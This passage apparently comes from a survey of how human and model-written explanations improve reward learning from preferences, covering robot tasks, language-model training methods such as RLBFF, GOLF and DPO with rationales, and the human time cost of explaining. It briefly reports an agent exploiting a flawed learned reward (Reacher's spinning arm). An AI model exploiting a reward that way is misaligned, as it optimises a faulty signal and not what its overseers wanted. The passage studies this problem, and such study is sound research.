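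A separate experiment tested whether the reward would carry over to a task with no comparisons. The models trained on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall to a goal. The unseen task was to lift it to the goal with no wall. A model that has learned how a wall changes pushing could, in principle, apply that to lifting.

With plain comparisons, the model judged 54.7% of the pairs from the unseen task correctly, hardly better than guessing. The adapted baseline scored 55.3%, the loose variant 62.7% and the strict variant 66.3%. The test had only 100 pairs, so the strict variant got about 12 more right than plain comparisons did, and it still got about a third of the pairs wrong. On pushing past a wall, a task the models had trained on, both variants did worse than plain comparisons, at 84% and 82% against 89%.

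### Does the agent behave better?

Reacher's spinning arm shows why an improvement in a reward model's accuracy needs to be checked against the agent's behaviour. Hwang and colleagues used the learned rewards to label stored trajectories of varying quality, then trained agents on the labelled trajectories (offline reinforcement learning). After the colour swap, agents trained on ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than agents trained on either multi-task baseline, most clearly on Pick and Pull. The result on Pull is odd, because ReCouPLe's reward models had predicted fewer comparisons correctly on that task. On the unseen lifting task, both ReCouPLe variants again beat the baselines, by up to a factor of two.

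These agents had less opportunity to exploit a bad reward than those Tien and colleagues trained, because offline methods generally keep an agent close to the stored behaviour. The spinning arm failed because it could try speeds that nobody had compared, and a spurious feature that looks harmless in stored trajectories could still cause problems for an agent that is free to explore. A stronger test would let agents explore freely in Reacher, training them on a ReCouPLe reward learned with explanations about distance to the target.

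### Evidence from other methods

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, ran a cleaner experiment on whether explanations can affect which feature an agent learns to use when several fit the training data equally well. Their agents earned a reward for choosing the odd one out in a group of objects. In training, the correct object had a unique colour, a unique shape and a unique texture, so an agent could use any of the three to find it. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Agents that also had to predict explanations mentioning only one of the features chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, even when it was shape or texture.

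This worked without a second task to break the tie, probably because the explanations varied. An agent can learn to predict "the cube is larger" without perceiving the objects if the sentence is always the same, but it has to perceive texture to predict which texture an explanation will mention. Random explanations unrelated to the objects present gave no benefit, so the extra prediction task did not help by itself. But a program wrote the explanations, and the agents learned from the task's own reward rather than from anyone's judgements.

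In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare a total of 350 pairs of trajectories of a simulated off-road robot and to tick explanations such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness" on a fixed list. The researchers trained a reward model to predict both the choices and the ticked explanations. They added the model's output to the existing reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, and tested the robot on new obstacle courses. Three judges also compared the resulting behaviour without knowing which method had produced it.

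| Training of the reward model | Success (weight 0.1 / 0.2) | Judges' preference (weight 0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 67% / 65% | 33% / 23% |
| With explanations | 73% / 68% | 65% / 67% |
| With regularisation | 75% / 82% | 68% / 82% |
| With both | 78% / 73% | 67% / 80% |

Regularisation here is a penalty on rewards that are large or that change abruptly from one step to the next. It requires no input from the annotators, and used alone it did at least as well as the explanations on both measures. Adding explanations to it increased success at one weight and reduced it at the other, although the robot kept further from obstacles at both. With so few judges and runs, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

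The result doesn't contradict Hwang and colleagues, because this data had no planted spurious feature. A penalty that favours small, smooth rewards can't reveal whether size or colour was the reason for a choice. But it can make up for some of the faults of a reward model trained on few comparisons, and ReCouPLe's baselines include no such penalty. Some of the improvement on the unseen lifting task, where no single colour was misleading the models, might therefore have been possible without explanations.

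Free-text human explanations have had mixed results in text classification. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, 2022) tested classifiers that learned to produce human-written explanations along with their answers. This could make the classifiers rely less on spurious features when training data was scarce, but tended to make them rely more on those features when data was plentiful. Producing an explanation doesn't force a model to base its answer on it. ReCouPLe does tie the two together, which is a reason to expect better results, but its published tests contain no explanations from people.

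Other methods address spurious features without asking anyone for an explanation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti) uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which further comparisons to request. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) has a language model infer what a person wanted by contrasting behaviour the person preferred with behaviour they did not. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, rewards based on that inference carried over better than rewards based on objects' visual similarity or their names.

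A language model could probably have guessed the explanation in the cube tests too, since the task description already asked for the larger cube. It would have much less information to guess from if one person wanted the large box for their toys and another wanted the red one because it matched the room.

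## Do explanations help when the agent is a language model?

A language model can take a comment on its behaviour as direct input, because the behaviour is also text. A robot can use a comment such as "it moved at a slower pace" only after a program has turned it into numbers. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, the next token (a word or part of a word) is the action, and a complete response is a trajectory. Nobody has to list features in advance, and the model can often use a comment immediately to write a better response.

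In most recent studies, a language model also writes the comments. A fall in the number of human judgements may therefore mean that each person's explanation taught the agent more, or that the model did work people would otherwise have done.

### Rewriting to fit a comment

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) used comments from people. A language model wrote three summaries of each of several thousand Reddit posts. Hired annotators chose the better of two, then described the most important shortcoming of the third in their own words. Such comments often both explain and correct, as in the invented example "it never mentions why she moved out".

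The model then received the post, the faulty summary and the comment, wrote five new versions of the summary, and estimated how well each dealt with the comment. Finally, GPT-3 learned to write the best version from the post alone. This last step matters because nobody will comment when the finished model is in use.

After training on 5,000 rewrites of faulty summaries, GPT-3 produced summaries that human evaluators preferred to a person's summary 31.3% of the time. The rate was 27.3% after training on the original faulty summaries and 28.9% after training on summaries the annotators wrote themselves. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the advantage of training on rewrites rather than annotator-written summaries could be due to chance.

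Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on the annotators' plain comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries. This beat every model trained on rewrites or summaries alone. Using comments and comparisons together did better still, producing summaries that were preferred to human-written ones 50.8% of the time. The comments therefore added something that the comparisons lacked, although picking from 64 summaries makes the system much slower to use.

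Some of the improvement came from having a second try. In a control where the model had no comment, evaluators still preferred the rewrite to the original 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% when it had one. Choosing the best of five rewrites raised this to 69.1%. The comments also changed what the model fixed. Rewrites addressed the annotator's main complaint 49.6% of the time with the comment and 30.8% without it.

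The results may depend on who writes the comments. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier report on the method, claimed roughly human-level summaries from only 100 comments. When Scheurer and colleagues used 100 comments from hired annotators, the trained model did worse than the one that had written the original summaries. They suspect the comments made the difference, because in the earlier study the researchers wrote the comments themselves and often stated what the new summary should include.

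### Turning comments into yes-or-no questions

Researchers can also train a reward model on comments. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected a large set of human comments for this kind of work in *HelpSteer3*. More than 7,000 annotators wrote 50 to 250 words about how helpful each response was, and were not allowed to use language models.

In *RLBFF*, much the same team (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used about 40,000 of these prompts, each with two responses and up to three comments per response. A language model turned each comment into short principles with a yes or no, such as "clarity: yes" or "includes inline comments: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The team kept a principle only if all of the response's other annotators had made a similar point, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. In a check of 126 examples, at least two of three volunteers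 agreed with the language model's reading 88.9% of the time.

The reward model receives a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts whether the response satisfies the principle. Its reward is

$$r = \ln P(\text{yes}) - \ln P(\text{no})$$

A response with a 90% chance of counting as clear scores ln 9, or about 2.2, while one with a 50% chance scores 0. The table gives accuracy on two standard tests. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the better answer has the plainer style.

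| Reward model | RM-Bench | Its hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 79.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Many principles, always asked about accuracy | 81.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
| Many principles, asked about the relevant one | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

The benefit is clearest on the hard pairs, where an attractive style is a spurious feature and the model trained on comparisons often chose the worse answer because of it. On the easy pairs, where the better answer also looks better, that model did better than the full method, scoring 89.2 to 85.5.

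The JudgeBench result is weaker evidence about training on explanations, because most of the gain disappeared when the researchers stopped telling the reward model which principle to apply to each kind of question. A user who knows which principle matters can supply it at test time, but the comparison-based model never received that extra information.

### Reward models that write before they score

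Some reward models write a critique of a response's strengths and faults before they score it. In the basic design, described in *MM-RLHF* (2025), one part of the model learns to write critiques like human annotations, and a second part scores the response using both the prompt and the critique. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, adds that critiques can suggest improvements as well as explain the score.

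Wang and colleagues built a version of their reward model that reasons in text before answering yes or no. It learned to do this from the correct answers, not by imitating the annotators' prose. It scored 86.2 on RM-Bench and 81.4 on JudgeBench, but took over ten seconds per task, while the version without this reasoning took less than a tenth of a second. It also did worse on a human-labeled test of qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition, scoring 83.8, against 91.6 for the faster version and 89.5 for the model trained on comparisons. Wang and colleagues suspect that the underlying reasoning model had learned to give most weight to correctness.

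Training Qwen3-32B, a language model, with the slower reward model raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult requests, from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the comparison-based reward raised it to 47.5. The two reward models differed both in their data and in whether they reasoned first, so the gap can't be attributed to the human comments alone.

Poor critiques can be worse than none. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added model-written critiques to the training data of a small reward model. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised its accuracy on reasoning questions from 0.55 to 0.75, while critiques from a much weaker model lowered it to 0.43.

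A critique can also lead to the right choice for the wrong reason, and checking only the choice would miss this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) therefore uses critiques from people as the standard for scoring a model's critique. If the model makes five points, people made four, and three match, its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4. The combined score, 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), is 0.67. *EnGRICH* (2026) similarly splits a critique into single claims before matching them.

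### Predicting the reason for a choice

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added explanations to ordinary preference data. Their starting point is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's score is

$$s(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

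where x is the prompt, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a fixed copy from before training. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the difference in scores into a probability. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred response has become 20 times as likely as it was, and the rejected one half as likely. The difference in scores is 0.37, the predicted probability of the choice is 0.59, and the loss is 0.53.

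Just and colleagues add a term for the explanation e:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big) - \gamma \ln \pi(e \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$$

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and γ sets the weight of the explanation. The model has to learn both to make the choice and to produce the reason for it.

After plain DPO on 9,000 comparisons from a dataset called Orca, the trained model beat its starting point about 60% of the time, with GPT-4o as the judge. With explanations, it reached that rate after only 3,000 comparisons and eventually passed 66%. But no person wrote any of the explanations. In the main experiments, the model about to be trained, a version of Mistral-7B, wrote them after being shown each pair and told which answer was preferred.

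Such an explanation can't contain anything new about the person who made the choice, but it can link the choice to what the model already knows about good writing. General explanations helped sooner than detailed ones, perhaps because words like "clear" and "concise" apply to many pairs. Brevity may also explain part of the gain. Models trained with explanations on Orca wrote responses less than a fifth as long as those from models trained without them, even though the preferred responses in that dataset were already shorter than the rejected ones.

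A model trained on explanations shuffled between pairs won less than 1% of contests against one trained on the correct explanations, and a model trained on explanations reversed in meaning won 10%. The content of the explanations therefore matters, but neither test shows how much worse a bad explanation is than none.

### Learning to do without the comment

A model can learn to revise well and still write poor first drafts. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, where a model answered, received a comment and tried again, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded both attempts. First attempts improved little more than they did without comments. The paper proposes two remedies.

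The first, self-distillation, trains the model to produce its revised answer from the original question alone. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers and favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and one of four first attempts at a puzzle is right, but all four second attempts are right after comments. Each second attempt then scores the same as its group's average, so the model learns nothing from them. Song and colleagues instead subtract the first attempts' average, 0.25, which gives each revised answer a weight of 0.75. A correct revision gets zero weight only when all the first attempts are correct too.

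Strictly, the training should also correct for generating the revised answer from a prompt that included the comment. This correction multiplies together one ratio per token. If each token is 5% less likely without the comment, the correction for a 200-token answer is about 0.00004. Song and colleagues omit it, which biases the result slightly but makes training much more stable.

The second remedy, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the comment on its own answer, in addition to training it on the usual reward. It resembles the extra prediction task that Lampinen and colleagues gave their agents. The model can then learn from every failed answer, which is valuable when successes are rare, as on one puzzle where the untrained model was right once in a thousand attempts.

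The learner was Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-235B, a model nearly 30 times its size, wrote the comments. The table shows results on first attempts, without comments. Language models graded the writing from 1 to 10; the other scores are shares of correct answers. Feedback Descent is an earlier method that uses comments to improve text without changing the model's weights.

| Task | Untrained | Feedback Descent | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Feedback modelling | Self-distillation |
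|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.880 | 0.802 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.978 | 0.976 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.905 | 0.830 |
| MATH500 (trained on DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.415 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.567 | 0.548 |
| AIME24 (trained on DAPO) | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.083 | 0.088 |
| MATH500 (trained on DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.424 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.636 | 0.598 |
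| AIME24 (trained on DeepMath) | 0.025 | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 8.25 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.40 | 8.80 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.30 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.39 | 6.71 |

The gains are very large on two of the logic puzzles and modest in mathematics. In Binary Matrix, two attempts with ordinary training did nearly as well.

Song and colleagues also tested replacing each comment with a statement of whether the answer was correct, without an explanation. Self-distillation then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves, so the content of the comments mattered as well as the second attempt.

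It is less clear what kind of content helped. A comment from a much stronger model can include part of the solution, and the main comparisons do not include a small model trained on the large model's answers. The paper cites users' existing criticism of chatbots as motivation for its method, but that criticism is usually shorter and vaguer than what Qwen3-235B would write.

### Learning from several failures at once

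GRPO gets no learning signal when every answer in a group fails. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, a method for this situation. It puts all the failed answers to a question into one prompt, with a critique of each, and the model writes a new set of answers. If all the original answers failed but a new one succeeds, the new answer replaces one of the failures.

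When all eight answers fail, every reward equals the average of 0 and nothing changes. Replacing one failure with a successful answer raises the average to 1/8, so the successful answer gets a weight of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The method also trains the model to revise, so that the replacements improve as training continues.

None of the feedback came from people. For open-ended requests, Qwen3-235B supplied both the rewards and the critiques. In mathematics, the critic saw the correct answer, and for exact instructions such as length limits, the feedback was a program's checks put into words. These are the results for Qwen-3-8B, where Critique-GRPO is an earlier method that revises each failure separately:

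| Test | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | GOLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 55.05 | 55.49 | 58.49 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 38.02 | 37.86 | 41.65 |
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 78.61 | 77.58 | 80.74 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 35.65 | 36.33 | 38.33 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 84.76 | 85.58 | 87.80 |

In code generation, GOLF scored 47.71, 3.63 points above GRPO and about level with another method that uses error messages.

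On five tests of open-ended requests, GOLF raised Qwen-3-8B's average score to 69.26, compared with 67.08 for the best alternative. The reported lead for Llama-3.1-8B is much larger, 50.19 to 40.92, but it depends on a doubtful number. The paper's table gives GOLF a length-adjusted win rate of 69.67 on one test, but the text reports a 12.7% improvement over a baseline of 43.19. If the text is right, the win rate is about 48.7, the average is about 46.7, and the lead shrinks from 9.3 points to 5.8. Huang and colleagues also report that GOLF matched that baseline's final results in fewer than half the training steps.

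Removing the critiques reduced average performance by 18.9% on open-ended requests, 4.9% in mathematics and 3.6% on instructions. Keeping the critiques but showing the model only one failed answer at a time reduced performance by 12.2%, 6.6% and 2.0%. In mathematics, showing the model several failures together helped more than the critiques did, even though the critic had the correct answer.

A comment can also focus the reward on the faulty passage, much as PREDILECT's highlights did for robot clips. If someone objects to a date in a response, the penalty can apply to that date alone. Huang and colleagues cite two projects that turn critiques into rewards for single tokens or passages. Song and colleagues object that this turns the comment back into numbers. The reward can mark the date as wrong but can't include the correct one.

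### Did a person write it?

People's comments are expensive. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their dataset and human evaluations, and Just and colleagues give cost as their reason for using a model instead. If model-written explanations reduce the number of comparisons needed from 9,000 to 3,000, that saves money. But it doesn't show that human explanations of 3,000 choices would work as well, because a model wrote all the explanations in that experiment.

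Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *More Than a Score*, take the replacement further. Their system recommends products, and a language model stands in for the real customer, who never comments on the suggestions. The model rates and reviews each new suggestion based on the customer's past ratings and summaries of their reviews.

As with the toy boxes, a model may miss a person's private reason. If someone prefers the shorter of two recipes because it has to fit on an index card, a model given only the choice will probably write that the shorter recipe is clearer. Training on that explanation would favour clear recipes of any length.

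*HelpSteer3* has the closest test to a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write comments like the annotators' and compared it with a model that was only prompted to write comments. A language model then edited responses using comments from one or the other. In the last row, the editor was also trained on people's edits.

| Source of the comments | Editor | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval | MT Bench |
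|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 |
| Prompted model | Prompted model | 84.6 | 64.6 | 9.11 |
| Model trained on human comments | Prompted model | 85.4 | 66.2 | 8.94 |
| Model trained on human comments | Model trained on human edits | 87.0 | 62.8 | 9.16 |

The second and third rows differ only in which model wrote the comments, one trained on human data or one that was only prompted. Training on human data helped slightly on two tests and hurt slightly on the third, and the Arena Hard difference is well within the margin of error. The prompted model's comments were also four to five times as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human data. Wang and colleagues found a clearer benefit from the whole system, especially on difficult requests, but that benefit depends on the human edits as well as the comments.

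A proper comparison would use the same choices twice, once with the reasons given by the people who made them and once with a model's guesses at those reasons. *HelpSteer3* already contains the human comments, and the method of Just and colleagues accepts any text as an explanation, so most of the materials exist. The most useful cases would be those where the person's reason and the model's guess differ.

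## How much human effort do explanations save?

Writing explanations takes people time, which can cancel out the time they save by giving fewer judgements. If a model writes the explanation instead, the person who made the judgement does no extra work.

### When does explaining pay?

A user's effort in training an agent includes the judgements and explanations they give, the behaviour they watch, and the time they spend. Most papers count only the judgements, which are the easiest of these to measure when a program simulates the user.

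Suppose a judgement takes t seconds, including the time to watch the behaviour, and an explanation takes another e seconds. Training without explanations needs n judgements, and training with them needs only a fraction f of that number. Explaining saves time if

$$f n (t + e) < n t, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f < \frac{t}{t + e}$$

| Time to explain | Explaining pays if the agent needs fewer than |
|---|---|
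| Half as long as judging | 67% of the judgements |
| As long as judging | 50% |
| Twice as long | 33% |
| Five times as long | 17% |
| Nine times as long | 10% |

Halving the number of judgements therefore saves time only if explaining takes less time than judging.

The effort that explanations save depends heavily on how long the behaviour takes to watch. The contractors who judged short clips for Christiano and colleagues needed about four seconds per comparison. If typing a reason for each comparison takes another 20 seconds, explanations save time only if they eliminate more than five in six comparisons. But if each comparison involves two 30-second robot videos, a judgement takes about 64 seconds, and explanations save time once they eliminate a quarter of the comparisons.

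If people explain only a share q of their judgements, the condition relaxes to f < t/(t + qe). If an explanation takes five times as long as a judgement, explaining a quarter of the judgements instead of all of them raises the break-even point from 17% to 44%.

The rule leaves out preparation. For example, Yang and colleagues had to record 321 trajectories and prepare 496 sentences to train their system before anyone could comment on the real robot arm. Later users can share the trained system.

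These are the published effort figures for five of the methods:

| Method and who gave the feedback | Judgements | Explanations | Behaviour watched | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITERS, a program | On average 3 marks (grid), 123.33 (highway), 4.34 (inventory) | One per mark | Up to 500, 500 and 300 trajectories | Not measured |
| EXPAND, three graduate students | 2,026, against 2,405 without explanations | Boxes with each judgement | Replays, within the time limit | At most 30 minutes with or without explanations |
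| PREDILECT, 40 online workers | 20 pairs per person in both groups | One group explained 61.44% of its preferences | 40 clips per person | About 25 minutes per session |
| Pragmatic feature preferences, 36 online workers | 30 pairs per person | One group described what mattered | Pictures only | Recorded, but no averages published |
| Comparative language feedback, ten people | 20 comparisons per person | 20 comments per person | 40 trajectories for the comparisons, 20 for the comments | 11.3% less per comment than per comparison |

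### Watching can cost more than explaining

Gajcin and colleagues conclude that ITERS, which turns explained complaints into penalties, can correct a reward with only a handful of marked trajectories. There were three marks in the grid and about four in the inventory task. But ITERS shows the user ten trajectories per round, and the tests ran for up to 50 rounds, or 30 in the inventory task. A person who watched every round would see about 167 trajectories per mark in the grid, 69 in the inventory task and 4 on the highway.

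If a trajectory takes ten seconds to watch, 500 of them take 83 minutes. Three explained marks at 30 seconds each take a minute and a half. Explanations can hardly shorten such a session unless they also reduce the time spent watching. A real user could stop as soon as the agent behaved well, so 500 is a maximum, but someone has to watch even the good trajectories to find out that they are good.

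An explanation written as a rule could reduce how much of the agent's behavior a user has to watch. Once a user has written that the limit is five orders a week, a program can check every new trajectory against it, and the user only has to look for other faults.

According to Gajcin and colleagues, the grid agent needed repeated marks only to make the penalty stronger, so the second and third marks gave it no new reason. A user who could say "this matters a lot" the first time might not need to repeat the complaint. But the published counts may understate the effort, because they cover only the best value of λ, the weight on complaints. Someone who had to compare all the tested values by watching the results might watch up to 2,000 trajectories in the grid, 1,500 on the highway and 1,200 in the inventory task.

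The break-even rule depends on f, which nobody can calculate for ITERS because Gajcin and colleagues did no run without explanations. Such a run would be most informative on the highway task, which had 123 marks. It would also show whether the user has to repeat the explanation. Every highway mark had the same explanation, the car's sideways position, so a person could give it once and let the program attach it to later marks.

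Watching also explains most of the time saving that Yang and colleagues found. Their users needed 11.3% less time to comment on a trajectory than to compare two, even with typing included. But a comment required watching the robot once and a comparison required watching it twice. Let w be the time to watch one trajectory, c the time to choose between two, and d the time to think of a comment and type it. Then

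$$w + d = 0.887\,(2w + c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = 0.774\,w + 0.887\,c$$

If we assume that watching a clip takes 20 seconds and choosing between two clips takes 3, a comparison takes 43 seconds. A comment that takes 11.3% less time, as in the study, would take about 38 seconds, including 18 for thinking and typing. With clips of one or two seconds, the same comment would take about 20 seconds, five times as long as a comparison by Christiano and colleagues' contractors. The saving is therefore unlikely to carry over to short clips.

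For long trajectories, though, users could have given about 113 comments in the time that 100 comparisons took. They didn't seem to need the extra comments, since they rated the robot higher after comments than after the same number of comparisons. The time per comment varied more than the time per comparison, which Yang and colleagues put down to some trajectories needing more thought. A trajectory with no obvious fault is probably harder to comment on than one with a single obvious fault.

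In another test, the same ten people each commented on the robot's movement until they were satisfied, up to a limit of ten comments. The distribution of the number of comments needed had two peaks. Yang and colleagues suspect that the robot's 32 stored trajectories didn't include what some people wanted, in which case no comment could have saved them effort.

### How cheap can an explanation be?

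The most direct evidence on time comes from EXPAND, in which trainers draw boxes around the objects that mattered. Guan and colleagues gave trainers at most 30 minutes per run in the driving game Enduro, in sessions of about five minutes. Trainers gave an average of 2,405 judgements without boxes and 2,026 with them. If they used the full half hour, each judgement took 0.75 seconds without boxes and 0.89 with them, so the boxes added only 0.14 seconds, or 19%.

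Object-tracking software must have produced most of the boxes, since nobody can draw one in 0.14 seconds. The program also applied each judgement and its boxes to all the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier, so the counts are probably of judged frames rather than key presses. The ratio between the two counts should still be a fair guide to the effort of explaining, provided that trainers who drew boxes pressed the keys in much the same way as those who didn't.

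At that cost, EXPAND saves time if it needs fewer than 84% of the judgements. In simulation, it needed about 65% in Pixel-Taxi and Pong. If people got the same reduction, the boxes would save nearly a quarter of their time:

$$\frac{0.65}{0.84} \approx 0.77$$

This estimate is rough because it combines a simulated saving in two games with human timings from a third. Guan and colleagues' claim of over 30% fewer human signals also comes from simulation.

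The experiment with people is a more direct test because it gave both methods the same amount of time, which is a better basis for comparison than the same number of judgements. EXPAND's agents scored higher even though their trainers gave 16% fewer judgements. The explanations therefore helped the agents more than the judgements they replaced would have, at least for three graduate students using good object-tracking software. We can't tell from the experiment how many minutes EXPAND would need to match the other method's final score.

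Peng and colleagues timed people and asked them about their effort. In their mushroom task, 12 people made plain comparisons, 12 also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and 12 did both and described which features mattered. Everyone answered 30 queries, then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I was frustrated with providing labels".

| Compared with plain comparisons | Feature questions | Feature questions and descriptions |
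|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | Longer (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |
| Describing preferences | Harder (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| Frustration | Higher (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large, in the same direction, if the two kinds of query took equal effort. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters is more natural than giving feedback on every feature. That is plausible, but the third group also answered the feature questions, and it is hard to see why adding a description would make the same questions quicker and less frustrating. Different people answered each kind of query, so the third group may have been faster or more patient to begin with.

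With only 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real increase in the time people spent. In a comparison this small, a difference has to be about one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. If the standard deviation of people's times was half the average, descriptions could have added 50% to the time without the difference reaching significance. Peng and colleagues don't report the average times, which readers would need to work out the break-even point.

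The task also made explaining unusually easy because participants worked from a written reward function rather than their own preferences. Peng and colleagues kept the descriptions short by not asking which features were irrelevant, partly because there might be many. This saves effort but makes forgetting a feature more harmful.

### Halving the judgements

PREDILECT, which turns typed reasons into highlighted parts of a clip, comes closest to the rule's simplest case. Holk and colleagues found that it learned faster from 200 comparisons than the standard method from 400 in simulated tests. So f is at most one half, and explaining saves effort if it takes no longer than judging.

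The study with people tested whether explanations would produce a better robot from the same number of judgements. Both groups judged 20 pairs each, so the study didn't test this saving. The people who explained also did more work, because after each choice they had a text box to fill in, with the chosen clip still on the screen to rewatch. A session lasted about 25 minutes, including a tutorial and a survey, but Holk and colleagues don't report the time for each group separately.

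People could leave the explanation box blank if they weren't sure of their reasons, and they explained only about 53% of the pairs they saw. With q = 0.53 and f = 0.5, an explanation could take up to 1.9 times as long as a judgement before it stopped saving time overall. Explanations might well have been that quick in this study, since people spent at most 75 seconds per pair on average (20 pairs in 25 minutes) and most of the published explanations are a single short sentence. But the calculation assumes that real explanations reduce the number of judgements as much as the simulated ones did, and the simulated user named features that nearly revealed the true reward.

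A fairer test would follow EXPAND's design and give two groups 25 minutes each, one to make comparisons with explanations and the other to make as many as it could without them. The second group might get through 30 or 40 pairs instead of 20, and a robot trained on those pairs would be the right baseline for PREDILECT's.

In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) addressed this question earlier for text classification. They had people label film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the passages that supported the label. Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review, so it saves effort only if it cuts the number of labelled reviews needed by more than about half. The researchers suggested that explaining labels would sometimes be a better use of an annotator's time than labelling more reviews.

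Hancock, Varma and colleagues (2018) reported a much larger saving in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*. Their users explained in a sentence why, for example, a text did or didn't describe two people as married. A program turned each explanation into a rule and used the rules to label many other texts. This let users train comparable classifiers 5 to 100 times faster than by giving labels alone.

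A saving that large depends on having many unlabelled examples that a program can apply the rule to. Reinforcement learning agents produce plenty of unlabelled behaviour, and ITERS already applies a user's rule to stored trajectories. But it is harder to write a rule for "it passed too close to people" than for a phrase in a text, because somebody first has to measure the distance. The agent's behaviour also changes as it learns, unlike a fixed collection of film reviews. A rule that identifies all the bad trajectories at first may later miss a new fault, so the user has to keep watching.

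### When should a system ask why?

The simplest way to reduce the effort of explaining is to ask for fewer explanations. Hwang and colleagues tested this with ReCouPLe, which uses an explanation to separate the relevant part of a reward from the rest. They kept explanations for 25% of the comparisons and trained on the others as preferences without explanations. When they swapped the cubes' colours in the Pick task, the reward model predicted 78.3% of comparisons correctly, compared with 82% when every comparison had an explanation.

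Hwang and colleagues compare this with the 54% that a single-task model reached without explanations. Even against the fairer two-task baseline of 60%, a quarter of the explanations gave about five sixths of the benefit of the full set.

The times below assume that a comparison takes 4 seconds and an explanation takes 20. They also assume that the test with explanations for 25% of comparisons used 1,000 comparisons per task, as the main experiment did. The accuracies are for the Pick task after the colour swap, and all the models trained on two tasks.

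| Comparisons per task | Share explained | Accuracy | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | None | 0.69 | 133 |
| 200 | All | 0.73 | 80 |
| 1,000 | A quarter | 0.78 | 150 |
| 1,000 | All | 0.82 | 400 |

On these assumptions, 200 explained comparisons give higher accuracy than 2,000 plain ones and take less time. They would still save time as long as each explanation took less than nine times as long as a comparison. Going from there to 1,000 comparisons with a quarter explained adds five percentage points and takes another 70 minutes. Explaining the rest adds four more points and takes another 250 minutes. The accuracies come from separate experiments, so the small differences are uncertain, but explaining the rest looks like a poor use of time.

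These explanations were all the same sentence, so a person could write it once in 20 seconds and tell the system to reuse it. Real preferences have more varied reasons, so a person might need to explain more than a quarter of them. The experiment also included a deliberately misleading colour, which made explanations more useful than they would be where plain comparisons already work.

PREDILECT lets users decide which choices to explain. This saves effort because people skip the explanations they find hardest to write. But the choices that are easiest to explain may not be the ones whose explanations would most improve the reward model. For example, "It hit someone" is easy to write, but the model can probably learn that collisions are bad without that explanation.

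Basu and colleagues instead derived a way for the system to choose the query expected to reveal the most about the user's reward. These queries could include questions about which feature mattered. In simulation and with real users, the richer queries provided information faster than comparisons alone.

The toy boxes show how such a choice can work. Suppose the three reward models that tied on them, which scored only size, only redness or both, are equally likely. Suppose also that a person who cares about one feature names that feature, and a person who cares about both names either with equal probability. The expected information about which model is right is then

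| Next question | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Another large red box against a small blue one | 0 bits |
| A large blue box against a small red one | 0.32 bits |
| "Why?", about the choice the person has just made | 0.67 bits |

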